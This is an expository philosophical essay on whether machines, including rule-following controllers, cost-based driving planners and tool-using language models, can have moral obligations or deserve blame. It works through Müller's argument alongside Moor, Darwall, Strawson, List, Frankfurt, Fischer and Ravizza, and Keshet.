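# Can Machines Bear Obligation and Responsibility for Their Decisions?

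## The argument in outline, and the terms it uses

Philosophers who study the moral responsibility of machines ask whether a machine can have moral obligations and whether it can deserve praise or blame for what it does. A moral obligation is a moral requirement that binds an agent, so that breaking it without excuse is wrongdoing. According to the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophers agree that present-day computers are not moral agents in any sense that implies moral responsibility. They agree much less about why. Some point to the machine's lack of feeling, others to its lack of understanding, and others to the fact that engineers gave it whatever capacities it has.

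In April 2021, Vincent C. Müller, a philosopher of technology then at Eindhoven, argued that machines cannot bear obligation or responsibility for their decisions, in a text of about a page for AI4Europe, a European online platform for AI. He was criticizing "machine ethics", the project of giving machines an ethics of their own, which he thinks rests on a confusion about what machines are. His argument runs as follows.

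1. Only a being that is responsible for its actions can be under an obligation.
2. A being is responsible for an action only if it chose the action, and could have done otherwise, and knew what it was doing.
3. A device that executes a rule neither chooses nor knows what it is doing.
4. So such a device is not responsible for what it does, and has no obligations.
5. If the device behaves as though it had obligations, that does not show otherwise.

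Steps 1 to 3 entail step 4. Since responsibility needs both choice and knowledge, a device that lacked either one could not be responsible, so step 3 claims more than the argument needs. Step 5 answers the objection that a car that stops for pedestrians is doing its duty. Müller accepts inferring inner states from behaviour in humans, such as pain from a scream, but calls it a fallacy for machines. The behaviourist inference is the step from "it behaves like a person" to "it has what a person has inside".

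Müller's wording is looser than the list in one place. He writes that one must be responsible in order to *feel* obligation, but he concludes that machines do not *have* obligations. A person can have an obligation without feeling it, as when someone forgets a promise but is still bound by it. The conclusion therefore needs the stronger claim in step 1.

### From one device to all machines

Nothing in the five steps is yet about machines in general. They concern a device that executes a rule, and Müller's illustrations are a two-line braking rule and a toaster. He moves beyond them in a single sentence: "The same goes for an autonomous car." For the conclusion to cover every machine, the argument needs a further premise:

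6. Every machine is, in the relevant respect, like a device that executes a rule.

This could be a claim about the machines people have built so far, in which case it is an empirical generalisation that a new kind of machine could make false. It could also be a claim about anything that would count as a machine, on the ground that whatever runs on a computer executes a program. Müller seems to intend the second reading, because he objects to people who extrapolate from behaviour to "current and future machines" with intelligence, intentions or ethics, but he gives no separate argument for it. The second reading also raises a problem, since anyone who holds that a mechanical process at the lowest level rules out choice at every higher level has to explain why the same does not hold for nerve cells.

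How plausible premise 6 looks depends on the machine one has in mind, and at least three kinds matter here. A *fixed-rule controller* links each reading of its sensors to an action that an engineer wrote down beforehand. A thermostat is one. So are many factory robots, which according to Müller's survey article, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, still follow completely defined scripts, with minimal sensory input and no learning. A *system that plans by comparing costs* works differently. In a self-driving car, such a planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, predicts what other road users will do, and gives each path a total cost, for example

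cost = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × breach of traffic rules + w₃ × discomfort + w₄ × delay,

where the weights w₁ to w₄ fix how much each item counts. The car then takes the path with the lowest total. Engineers may choose the weights by hand or have the system estimate them from recorded driving. Either way nobody wrote "brake here" for this particular street, and with other weights the same scene would lead to another action.

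The third kind is a *language model that uses tools*. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which is a word or part of one. It computes a probability for every piece that might come next, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, until the predictions improve. Developers then usually train the model further to produce more of the kinds of answer that people or automatic checks rate well. To let it act as well as answer, they connect it to tools. When the model produces a command in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out, for example by searching the web, running code or sending an e-mail, and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the updated text.

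A language model executes a rule in one sense, because it computes each word by a fixed procedure. Some programs also pick at random among likely words, but chance is no closer to choice. However, no engineer wrote a rule for what the model should do when a user mentions a person on the road, and a sentence giving a reason to stop can change what the model produces next. Premise 6 is therefore almost trivially true of the controller, but it is a substantive claim about the language model, and whether it is true depends on what "the relevant respect" is.

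### Agents, patients and four ways of being responsible

A *moral agent* is a being that can have moral obligations and be responsible for meeting or breaking them. A *moral patient* is a being to which moral agents have obligations. An ordinary adult is both. A dog is a patient, since people ought not to torment it, but few would say that it does wrong when it steals food. Müller's survey article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nearly the same definitions, but defines the agent by obligation alone. This difference matters because step 1 of the argument claims that nothing could have moral obligations without the responsibility, and a definition cannot prove that claim. Müller calls it the standard view that AI systems are neither agents nor patients, but adds that this view has come under pressure.

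The word "responsible" causes more trouble, because it has at least four senses and people slide between them. To be *causally* responsible for an event is to have brought it about. *Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a faulty gasket that was responsible for a car's breaking down, though the gasket is not to blame. A *role* responsibility is a duty that comes with a position. A parent is responsible for looking after a child, a doctor for prescribing the right drug, and a patient for taking it correctly. *Legal* responsibility, or liability, is a duty in law to pay for or repair a harm. It often depends on fault, but under strict liability a manufacturer may have to pay even if no one proves fault, so liability can exist without moral blame. To be *morally* responsible for an action is to be related to it in a way that can make one deserve praise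 or blame for it.

All four can come up in one accident. Suppose a driverless bus injures a cyclist because its software mistook her for a shadow. The software is causally responsible, at least in part. An employee in a control room was responsible, by role, for watching the bus's cameras. The bus company is legally required to compensate the cyclist, perhaps even if it took every reasonable precaution. And if a manager had read reports of the same mistake and kept the buses running to save money, the manager deserves blame. Müller argues that the bus could not deserve blame as the manager does. This argument does not affect the claim that the software is causally responsible, and it does not cover whether a legislature could some day make the bus itself a legal person with its own funds, as companies are now.

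Step 1, the claim that only responsible beings have obligations, also depends on the sense of "responsible". If the word meant having a role with duties, the claim would be trivially true, because having such a role means having obligations. If it meant causal responsibility, the claim would not help Müller, because even a gasket can be causally responsible for something. The claim is informative and open to dispute only if the word means moral responsibility.

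The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related division of responsibility into role, cause, liability and *capacity*, which the superseded version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies to computers. Capacity is the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, to reason about what to do in light of them, and to control one's conduct accordingly. If a being lacks these abilities, asking whether it is to blame for an act may not even make sense. Müller makes a similar point when he writes that we do not hold small children or dogs fully responsible, because they do not fully know what they are doing. His word "fully" allows for degrees, whereas the argument about devices allows only a yes or no.

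Many philosophers besides Müller accept step 2. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, most analyses of moral responsibility share three conditions: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences and the ability to consider them, and freedom to choose the action. Müller's remark that we deserve praise or blame for actions "caused by your choices" covers the first and third. The *control condition* is the requirement that a responsible action come from the agent's own choice. The *epistemic condition* is the requirement that the agent know what it is doing, or be at fault for not knowing. The entry describes freedom to act as probably the most important requirement and also among the most contested, so step 2 is widely accepted partly because people mean different things by "choice".

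### Thin and thick agency

"Agent" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, common among engineers and in early writing on AI ethics, an agent is "a thing that does something", such as software that sorts mail. In the strong sense, an agent is something to which we can assign moral responsibility, with its praise and blame. "Autonomous" has a similar pair of senses. An autonomous vehicle operates to some degree without human control, but the autonomy on which philosophers base responsibility and personhood requires much more. Müller notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that responsibility implies autonomy in the strong sense, but that a machine can have much autonomy in the weak, technical sense without raising any question of responsibility.

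James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, first published a typology of the range between thin and thick in 2006, and much of the later literature uses it. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) describes the kinds this way.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose behaviour has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's simplest example is a digital watch that helps its owner arrive at appointments on time. A more serious one is the robot jockey used in Qatar's camel races, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right sum, and a device that warns pilots when they are close to the ground. Implicit agents can also be unethical, such as a home computer that a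 virus has caused to send spam.

An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what ought to be done, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor thought in 2009 that such machines existed only in fiction. His hopeful example is a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first. A *full ethical agent* also makes ethical judgements and can often justify them, and it has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about things) and free will. Moor's example is a normal human adult.

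The borders between the four kinds of agent are less firm than their names suggest. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and describes the explicit agent as one that has general principles "or at least" acts as if it had them. That is a large concession, because Müller's fifth step depends on the difference between acting from principles and acting as if one had them. The standard for explicit agents also varies. Müller's survey article gives the example of a machine that uses formal methods to estimate utility. That standard is far lower than what Moor's relief worker would need, and a cost-comparing planner might come close to meeting it.

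Moor and Müller agree about responsibility more than their different terms make it seem. Moor does not expect full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, if at all. If a robot that is an explicit ethical agent goes wrong, he proposes that we hold it causally responsible and repair it, as we do with a faulty gasket. They disagree about whether anything short of a full ethical agent should be called "ethical". Moor thinks an explicit agent would act from ethics and not merely in accordance with it. In the AI4Europe text, Müller calls a machine good only in the sense that Aristotle called a knife good, meaning that it serves its purpose well, and he places the obligations with the people who make it.

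### Müller's conditions in 2026

Müller's revised encyclopedia article, which he dates to early 2026, describes the requirements for thick agency in more detail than the 2021 text did. A moral agent in this sense must have knowledge about the world (the epistemic condition), be able to act in the world (the control condition) and be able to act on reasons, especially on preferences it has reflected on (the normative condition). It must also have *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as joy or suffering.

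Two of the four conditions have counterparts in the 2021 article, but their content has shifted. Knowing what one is doing has become knowledge about the world, and the earlier demand for a choice that could have gone otherwise has become an ability to act in the world. Taken at face value, the new versions are easier for a machine to meet. A warehouse robot acts in the world, and a system that maps its surroundings arguably knows them in a modest sense. The article mentions free will only indirectly, as something philosophers associate with personhood, to which moral agency is "closely related". The normative condition, which is new as a separate requirement, therefore takes over much of the role that choice had in the older argument. Müller applies this condition cautiously, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it is tempting to say current AI has no real values, just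 preferences on which it may act, since it cannot reflect on its values or change them. He also reports a technical analysis of language models by Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, who found no individual agent, no norms made by the system itself, and no shaping of the agent by its interactions.

Sentience is the larger addition. In 2021 Müller remarked that kicking a car that will not start does not hurt it, and then said that one cannot praise or blame a machine. His argument did not connect the first point, about moral patients, to the second, about moral agents. The 2026 list connects them by making the capacity to suffer or enjoy a condition of moral agency. Müller can then reach his conclusion even about a machine that made choices and had knowledge, but only if a being that could follow moral reasons could not be blamed because it felt nothing.

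## Can something have obligations without being responsible?

Feeling an obligation, having one and being to blame for breaking one are different things. A man who dreamt that he promised his neighbour a lift may wake up feeling obliged to drive her, but he has no obligation to do so because he made no promise. If a woman promises to meet someone and misses the meeting because a fault in her calendar changed the time, she has broken her promise, though few people would blame her.

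Müller's argument needs a premise about having obligations. Such a premise could mean either of two things:

- An agent has an obligation to do something only if it would deserve blame for failing to do it on that occasion.
- Only a being that is capable of deserving blame can have obligations at all.

The argument about machines requires only the claim about capable beings, which is also much easier to defend than the claim about particular occasions.

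### Ought implies can

One traditional support for the premise is the principle that "ought implies can". A lifeguard whom robbers have chained to a post has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) argues that, by conceptual necessity, an agent has an obligation at a given time only if it then has both the ability and the opportunity to fulfil that obligation. A strong swimmer in a desert has the ability to rescue people from drowning but not the opportunity. Vranas derives the principle from three claims: obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons for action to potential actions, and potential actions to ability plus opportunity.

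This would exclude a toaster if toasters never act, because a thing with no potential actions has no reasons for action and so no obligations. But dogs act, and so do robots in the thin sense of "agent". A dog alone with a plate of sausages is able to leave them and has the opportunity to, so the principle doesn't rule out a duty to do so. We can exclude the dog only by saying that a being "can" do its duty only if it can recognise the duty as a reason and act on it. That is plausible, but it already contains much of what responsibility requires. Ought-implies-can therefore gives the first premise little support of its own.

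The principle is also in dispute. Suppose a man owes a friend money, due on Friday, and gambles it away. Many people would say he still ought to repay it on Friday, although he no longer can. Defenders of the principle can reply that the obligation lapsed when he lost the money, and that he is to blame for making himself unable to pay. Ordinary judgement does not clearly favour them. According to the University of Waterloo's *People attribute moral obligation and blame, regardless of ability*, the philosophers John Turri and Wesley Buckwalter found that people routinely attribute moral obligations to those who cannot meet them. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment in which participants judged that an agent ought to do what he could not do, but only when he was to blame for the inability. Surveys cannot settle whether the principle is true, but these make it harder to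 believe that it follows from what "ought" and "can" ordinarily mean.

### Obligation as something others may demand

Stephen Darwall, a philosopher at Yale, connects obligation to responsibility more directly. In *What Are Moral Reasons?* (2017), he holds it to be a conceptual truth that an act is wrong exactly when it is of a kind that anyone would deserve blame for doing without an adequate excuse. To blame someone, in his sense, is not only to find fault with them but to address a demand to them that they take responsibility for what they did and hold themselves accountable, for instance by feeling guilty.

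Darwall's argument starts from a disagreement that people can coherently have. Suppose two people agree that morality most favours giving away half of one's income. One thinks that giving less is wrong, while the other thinks the sacrifice is so large that giving less is permissible. They agree that the moral reasons most favour giving half but disagree about whether it is obligatory, so an obligation cannot simply be whatever the moral reasons favour most. According to Darwall, they disagree about whether someone who keeps the money without an excuse is to blame. He traces the distinction between what is obligatory and what morality most favours to the philosopher Francisco Suárez, who in the early seventeenth century separated law, which binds, from counsel, which only recommends.

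People other than the victim can make the demand. In *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, Darwall distinguishes a promise-breaker's accountability to the friend they let down from their accountability to the moral community, on whose behalf anyone may hold them to account.

If Darwall is right, a toaster cannot have obligations. Someone can shout at it for burning the bread, but it cannot take the demand as a reason or hold itself accountable. His view also makes Müller's phrase "feel obligation" seem less like a mistake. In *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) lists the sense of obligation with guilt and remorse, among the attitudes people have towards themselves because others may make demands on them. A being can have an obligation without feeling it, but on this view it can have no obligations unless it is able to accept at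 least some demands on itself.

This makes the premise nearly true by definition, and a critic can reject the definition. They might hold that an obligation is whatever the best set of rules would require, and that a rule can apply to a thing even if it could never answer for breaking it. Darwall would reply that this describes a standard for judging behaviour, not a duty. For example, brakes ought to work in the rain, and an engineer may call them bad if they fail, but nobody thinks the brakes have done wrong.

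### Excuses and exemptions

A day nurse leaves a patient's six o'clock injection off the chart. The patient is asleep and nothing suggests that anything is missing, so the evening nurse does not give the injection. She owes it to the patient, but she is not to blame for failing to give it. Some philosophers would deny that she has this duty, because they think what people ought to do depends on the evidence they have. If they are wrong, then a person can breach an obligation without deserving blame, and the premise about particular occasions is false.

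The nurse's case doesn't challenge the premise about capable beings, because she can clearly deserve blame. Darwall accepts cases like hers. His formula includes the words "without adequate excuse", and he says outright that an act can be wrong without being blameworthy. A defender of Müller has to show that the toaster's innocence is of a different kind from the nurse's.

Strawson's lecture explains the difference. It concerns what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which are people's responses to one another's good will, ill will or indifference. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent it less. Strawson divided the considerations that reduce or remove resentment into two groups.

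Philosophers now call pleas such as "He didn't realise", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative" *excuses*. Excuses change how one sees the injury but not how one sees the person. Others may still demand consideration from him, and it turns out that he did not lack it. Pleas such as "He's only a child" and "That's purely compulsive behaviour", which philosophers call *exemptions*, change how one sees the person. They invite what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which one thinks about how to manage, treat or train someone. He wrote that one can fight a person whom one sees wholly in this way but not quarrel with him, and negotiate with him but not reason with him. Strawson grouped a few temporary conditions with the exemptions, such as acting under post-hypnotic suggestion or great strain, where people say "He wasn't himself" of someone they normally hold responsible.

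He then concluded, as Müller's argument requires, that to the extent that people see someone as exempt, they do not see that person as subject to the kind of demand they mean by moral obligation. An excuse like the nurse's therefore removes the blame but leaves the duty in place, whereas an exemption like the toaster's removes both.

Strawson described how people regard one another, which leaves open whether they are right to do so. Suppose a man in the grip of a delusion stabs a stranger. Many people would say that he did something wrong, even if he was incapable of responsibility at the time. If he did, then an exempt being can break an obligation and the premise is false. A defender of the premise can answer that something dreadful happened, that others may have had a duty to prevent it, and that a responsible person who did the same would have done wrong. All of that can be true even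 if the man had no obligation. It is hard to find a fact that would settle which description is correct. But if he could not have responded to any demand, it is unclear what saying that he broke a duty adds.

### Children, dogs and a sleeping driver

A driver who falls asleep at the wheel cannot steer or understand reasons, but he is not exempt in the way the toaster is. If he felt drowsy and carried on to save time, he broke a duty to stop while he was still awake, and he has no excuse. If he instead had a first seizure without warning, he has an excuse, and perhaps he broke no duty, since he could not have kept the car on the road. In either case he remains a responsible agent, and his other duties, such as repaying a loan, continue while he is unconscious. The capacity that the premise requires must therefore be one that a being can have without using it at every moment, and the toaster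 never has that capacity.

Small children are exempt at first and become responsible by degrees. Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that toddlers act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. A parent who tells a two-year-old "You mustn't bite" is mostly training the child, but the same words state a duty when said to a seven-year-old who knows that biting hurts and why that matters. Strawson observed that between these stages parents can take neither a purely objective attitude to the child nor the attitude they take to adults. They start holding the child to account before the child can fully answer, and he described these "rehearsals" as gradually becoming the real thing. The seven-year-old may also have a duty not to bite but no duty to keep a family secret whose importance she cannot grasp. The premise is therefore more accurate as a matter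 of degree, with a being having obligations only to the extent that it can answer for them. Müller's remark that children are not "fully" responsible fits this version, under which a machine could in principle have a few obligations without having all those of an adult.

Dogs remain exempt because, although a dog can learn not to take food and may cower when caught, it cannot consider whether taking the food was unfair. People say a guide dog is "on duty", but they mean that it has a job. The moral duties belong to the people who train and keep it. Dogs also show that Darwall's formula needs Strawson's distinction. Biting a child is the kind of act that would be blameworthy without an excuse, and a dog that bites may have no excuse in the narrow sense, since nobody pushed it and it wasn't mistaken about anything. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the dog did wrong, so the formula must apply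 only to agents who can be blamed in the first place.

### Companies

A company has legal duties, such as paying its taxes, and many people think it also has moral ones, such as compensating villagers whose river it has poisoned. Yet it has no mind apart from the minds of the people in it. If companies have moral obligations but cannot be responsible, Müller's first premise is false. If they can be responsible, the example does not refute the premise, but then something without a mind of its own has met the conditions of choice and knowledge, which raises the question of why a computer could not. A defender of Müller can avoid both conclusions by saying that "the company ought to pay" is shorthand for what certain people ought to do.

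Christian List, a philosopher in Munich who developed a theory of group agents with Philip Pettit, thinks the shorthand fails. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he counts something as an intentional agent if it represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on both representations. Economists explain what firms do, and political scientists explain what states do, by attributing beliefs and goals to them. List argues that if an explanation cannot do without a property, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real. A crowd of pedestrians fails this test because attributing a goal to the crowd doesn't improve any explanation.

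He adds that a group's view on a question need not match its members' views, and in extreme cases no member shares it. For example, the board of a ferry company will open a new route if the route is safe, lawful and profitable, and the three directors vote on each point separately.

| | Safe? | Lawful? | Profitable? | Open the route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
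| Cara | yes | yes | no | no |
| The board, by majority on each point | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The company opens the route although every director thinks it should not. The directors still bear some blame, since they agreed to the procedure and could see what the outcome would be. List accepts that people share responsibility for what a group does if they knowingly carry it out, authorise it or design the organisation, but he denies that their shares must add up to all of the responsibility.

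Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but after long legal proceedings, no one bore a share of responsibility that seemed to match the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible would make up the shortfall. List cautions that this alone proves nothing, because sometimes no human is to blame for the damage a hurricane does, and it does not follow that the hurricane is to blame.

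A group must also be fit to be held responsible, and List adapts three conditions for this from Pettit. The group must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and to respond to those judgements. It must have the information needed for those judgements, or reasonable access to it, and enough control to choose between its options. List thinks a well-organised company can meet all three conditions, for example when an ethics committee hears a complaint, judges a practice wrong and has it stopped. Pettit calls such a group "conversable", meaning that others can challenge it with moral reasons and get reasons back. On this account, companies are not a counterexample to Müller's first premise, because those with moral obligations are also capable of responsibility.

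List then extends the account to AI. He regards group agents as a special case of AI systems, with social rather than electronic hardware, and sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not meet the same conditions. He did not claim in 2021 that any existing system met them, and he saw a large gap between pursuing goals and making moral judgements. He also argues that designers are less directly connected to an AI system's actions than members are to a company's. What the members think and do makes up what the company thinks and does, whereas designers only help cause the system's behaviour, much as parents help cause the character of their grown children.

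That difference also counts against the analogy. A company can answer the villagers because somebody who works there reads their letter, understands what a poisoned river means to them and persuades colleagues to act. An AI system has no such members. List replies that different mechanisms could make something conversable, just as different mechanisms could make it an agent, so it does not matter how a company manages it. Semler defends the possibility of moral agents without consciousness, but she notes that companies have conscious members and does not rest her case on companies. Other philosophers doubt that group agents exist. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals coordinate their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist.

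Even if they do, the analogy leaves the main question about machines open. Suppose the polluting company replaced its staff one by one with software, until no human was left to read the villagers' letters. If the company had been answerable only because someone there understood the letters, it would at some point stop being answerable, unless the software understood them too. List's theory allows for software that does, but existing companies are poor evidence that such software is possible, because they recognise their duties through people.

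## Choice: what it takes for a decision to be one's own

Under Müller's second step, the control condition, a responsible agent must have chosen its action and been able to do otherwise. Computers seem to fail this condition because the same program with the same inputs gives the same output. But any reason this gives us to deny that computers choose may also be a reason to deny that anyone does.

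### Could it have done otherwise?

Determinism is the view that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. *Incompatibilists* think nobody could act freely in such a world. One of their arguments is that, if determinism is true, what a surgeon does this afternoon follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world a thousand years ago. She has no say over either, so she has no say over what follows from them and could not have done anything else. *Compatibilists* think she can still be free or responsible, and many reject some step of this argument.

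Whoever is right, the argument does not depend on what the surgeon is made of. If determinism means that the robot holding her instruments could not have done otherwise, it means the same for her. Nor would the absence of determinism be enough to set her apart, since an engineer can connect a computer to a device that draws numbers from radioactive decay, and hardly anyone would think that this made the computer free. Some incompatibilists say that people have a special power to start new chains of events, or that chance plays a different part in human decisions. If they are right, that power or that role for chance is what separates people from machines, and they still have to show that people have it and that machines could not.

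Many compatibilists have read "she could have done otherwise" as "she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to", which can be true even if determinism is. This reading seems too weak. A man who is terrified of spiders would pick one up if he chose to, but he may be unable to choose to. The reading also leaves open what choosing is, which is in dispute when the agent is a machine. A self-driving car would have taken the other lane if its planner had given that lane a better score, but this doesn't settle whether scoring lanes amounts to choosing one.

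### Frankfurt's case

In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible even when they have no alternative. In his example, a man called Black wants another man, Jones, to do a certain thing, say leak a confidential file. Black can control what Jones decides but would rather not reveal himself, so he will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against the leak. Jones decides to leak the file for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as much to blame as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt concluded that lacking an alternative excuses people only if they acted as they did *because* they lacked it.

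Incompatibilists, among them Robert Kane and David Widerker, answered by asking how Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign in Jones guarantees his decision, then the decision was already determined, and an incompatibilist will not grant that he is responsible for it. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided the other way before Black had time to act, so he had an alternative. Defenders of Frankfurt have tried to construct cases that avoid both problems, and philosophers still disagree about whether any of them works. Other incompatibilists, such as Derk Pereboom, drop the requirement of alternatives and say that responsibility depends on whether the action has its source in the agent or in factors beyond the agent's control.

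Some machines already have a counterpart to Black in Frankfurt's example. Companies often run a second program that checks what a chatbot writes and blocks certain answers. If the chatbot refuses a dangerous request on its own, the filter played no part in the refusal, even though it would have stopped the chatbot from delivering a dangerous answer. To find out whether the refusal was a choice, one has to look at how it came about.

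### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known compatibilist account of how a responsible action has to come about. They ask what the mechanism that actually produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation, would have done if the reasons had been different. Black does not affect the answer, because he is not part of that mechanism. On their account, a mechanism is reasons-responsive if it has both the capacity to recognise reasons and the capacity to produce a different action when the reasons differ. They also require that the mechanism be the agent's own.

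Suppose a clinic clerk has to fill a cancelled appointment, and she rings Mr Hall because he is ahead of Mrs Brook on the waiting list. To be *receptive* to reasons, she must be able to recognise a range of reasons for doing something else, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. If she would see Mrs Brook's worsening pain as a reason to ring her first, she should also see it as a reason if the pain were worse still. To be *reactive* to reasons, she must be able to act on the reasons she recognises. Fischer and Ravizza set this second standard low, requiring only that in some possible situation the mechanism would lead her to act differently for a good reason. With a higher standard, people who know what they ought to do but fail to do it would never be to blame.

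The philosopher Alfred Mele criticized this low standard with the example of a man so afraid of going outside that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. He would react to one reason, the fire, yet it seems harsh to blame him for missing a wedding next door.

The third condition is that the mechanism be the clerk's own. Fischer and Ravizza think people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. People do this when they come to see that their choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices, and base both beliefs on appropriate evidence.

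A fixed-rule controller in the clerk's place would offer each free appointment to the next name on the list, regardless of any message about pain. If an engineer added an urgency score from 1 to 10, the controller would react to the score, but not to a letter explaining that someone had typed it wrongly. It handles only the reasons the engineer foresaw, in the form the engineer expected. That falls well short of receptivity, and nothing in the controller could count as taking responsibility.

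A language model that reads the clinic's messages and uses its booking software is a harder case. It can offer Mrs Brook the appointment after reading that she is in severe pain, then change the offer back after reading that Mr Hall may have had a small stroke, even though nobody wrote a rule for either note. This behaviour looks much like receptivity, and since the model also makes the booking, it looks like reactivity too. But the model might be responding to features of the wording that usually accompany good reasons. Tests of moral judgement can check whether its answers stay the same when only the wording changes. Ownership is even harder to establish. The model can produce the sentence "That was my mistake", but its developers trained it on many apologies, so the sentence is weak evidence that it sees itself in the way Fischer and Ravizza require.

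### How a language model picks a word

The probabilities that a language model computes for the next piece of text begin as scores, one for each piece. A formula called the *softmax* converts them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of option i and pᵢ is its probability. T is the *temperature*, a positive number that the people running the model can set. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the given power, so every result is positive. Dividing by the sum over all the options makes the probabilities add up to 1.

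Suppose the clinic's model is about to write a name and only two options have any real chance. "Brook" has a score of 2 and "Hall" a score of 1. At temperature 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so Brook's probability is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or about 73%, and Hall's is about 27%. At temperature 0.5, the formula doubles both scores before applying exp, and the probabilities become about 88% and 12%. Lowering the temperature favours the leading option more strongly, while raising it brings the probabilities closer together.

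The program then chooses a word by *sampling*. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and, at temperature 1, writes "Brook" if the number is below 0.73 and "Hall" otherwise. Some programs first discard all but the most probable options, and others skip the draw and always take the option with the highest score. Most random numbers in computers are not truly random, because a fixed procedure computes them from a starting value, and the same starting value always gives the same numbers.

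The draw is no more a choice than a coin toss. If the program writes "Hall" because the number came out at 0.81, nothing about Mr Hall or Mrs Brook explains why. So even if a model might have written something else with the same input, that does not show that it chose what it wrote.

### Keshet's argument

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, builds a wider argument on this point. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows:

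1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent needs mental states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Models built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, have neither the meaningful states nor the ability to regard actions as their own.
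5. So such models are not fit to be held morally responsible.

To support the first premise, Keshet compares someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver commits himself to a course of action and can answer for it, which is not true of the person having the seizure. Negligence fits the premise less well, because people blame a father who forgets to collect his daughter from school even though he commits himself to nothing by forgetting. Keshet could reply that the father already had a commitment to his daughter and failed to live up to it. On that reading, the premise concerns what kind of being the father is, which is enough for the argument.

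The second premise is about what it takes to have a commitment. A woman who intends to keep a promise understands it as something she has bound herself to do, and can later recognise whether she kept it. Keshet contrasts this with derived meaning, which a sign or internal state, such as a thermometer reading, has only because people interpret it that way.

The conclusion follows without the third premise, but that premise explains why randomness is irrelevant. For Keshet, freedom means acting for reasons and owning what one does, so an unpredictable action need not be free. This view is close to Fischer and Ravizza's, and Keshet claims that language models fail even the compatibilist's standard.

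The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth premise. Keshet supports it by arguing that models learn in training which text tends to follow which, without grasping what the text is about. Models that "reason" by writing out intermediate steps only produce more text in the same way. When they generate several solutions, they usually select one by likelihood, by agreement among the solutions or by an outside score. As for sampling, Keshet writes that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

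That is right, but the program draws a number only after a long computation has turned the notes about the two patients into scores. Mrs Brook's pain made a difference during that computation, and if a language model chooses anything, it does so there. An operator can turn sampling off, but that makes it no easier to tell whether the model chooses. Similarly, if random noise in a few of the clerk's nerve cells tipped her decision when she was torn between two patients, we would not conclude that she had made no choice.

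The description of training also leaves out a stage. Keshet writes that developers do not use sampling in training and that the training objective concerns patterns in language. This fits the first stage, but further training usually follows, in which the model often produces its own answers by sampling and developers adjust it according to how well those answers score. A model trained this way has more than a record of which words follow which, because the success or failure of its own attempts has shaped it, though this doesn't give it commitments.

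### Do language models lack commitments?

Keshet's clearest evidence is that models are inconsistent. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, "without any capacity to reconcile these outputs". Part of this inconsistency is easy to explain, because people can also argue either side when asked, and a barrister who does so for a living may still have firm convictions. When shown both passages, a current model can often point out the conflict and withdraw one. The claim that models have no capacity to reconcile their statements is therefore too strong as a description of their behavior.

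A commitment involves more than consistency, however. Someone who commits to calling a patient back on Tuesday keeps to the plan while she does other things. She turns down arrangements that would prevent the call and resists being talked out of it for no good reason. If she forgets, she tries to make up for it. A language model on its own does little of this between conversations, because a conversation leaves the model unchanged. Developers can add a memory that stores "call Mrs Brook on Tuesday" and shows it to the model on the day. The model may then decline a conflicting task and, if it misses the call, send an apology. Training also leaves models with tendencies that persist across conversations, such as refusing certain requests even when a user insists.

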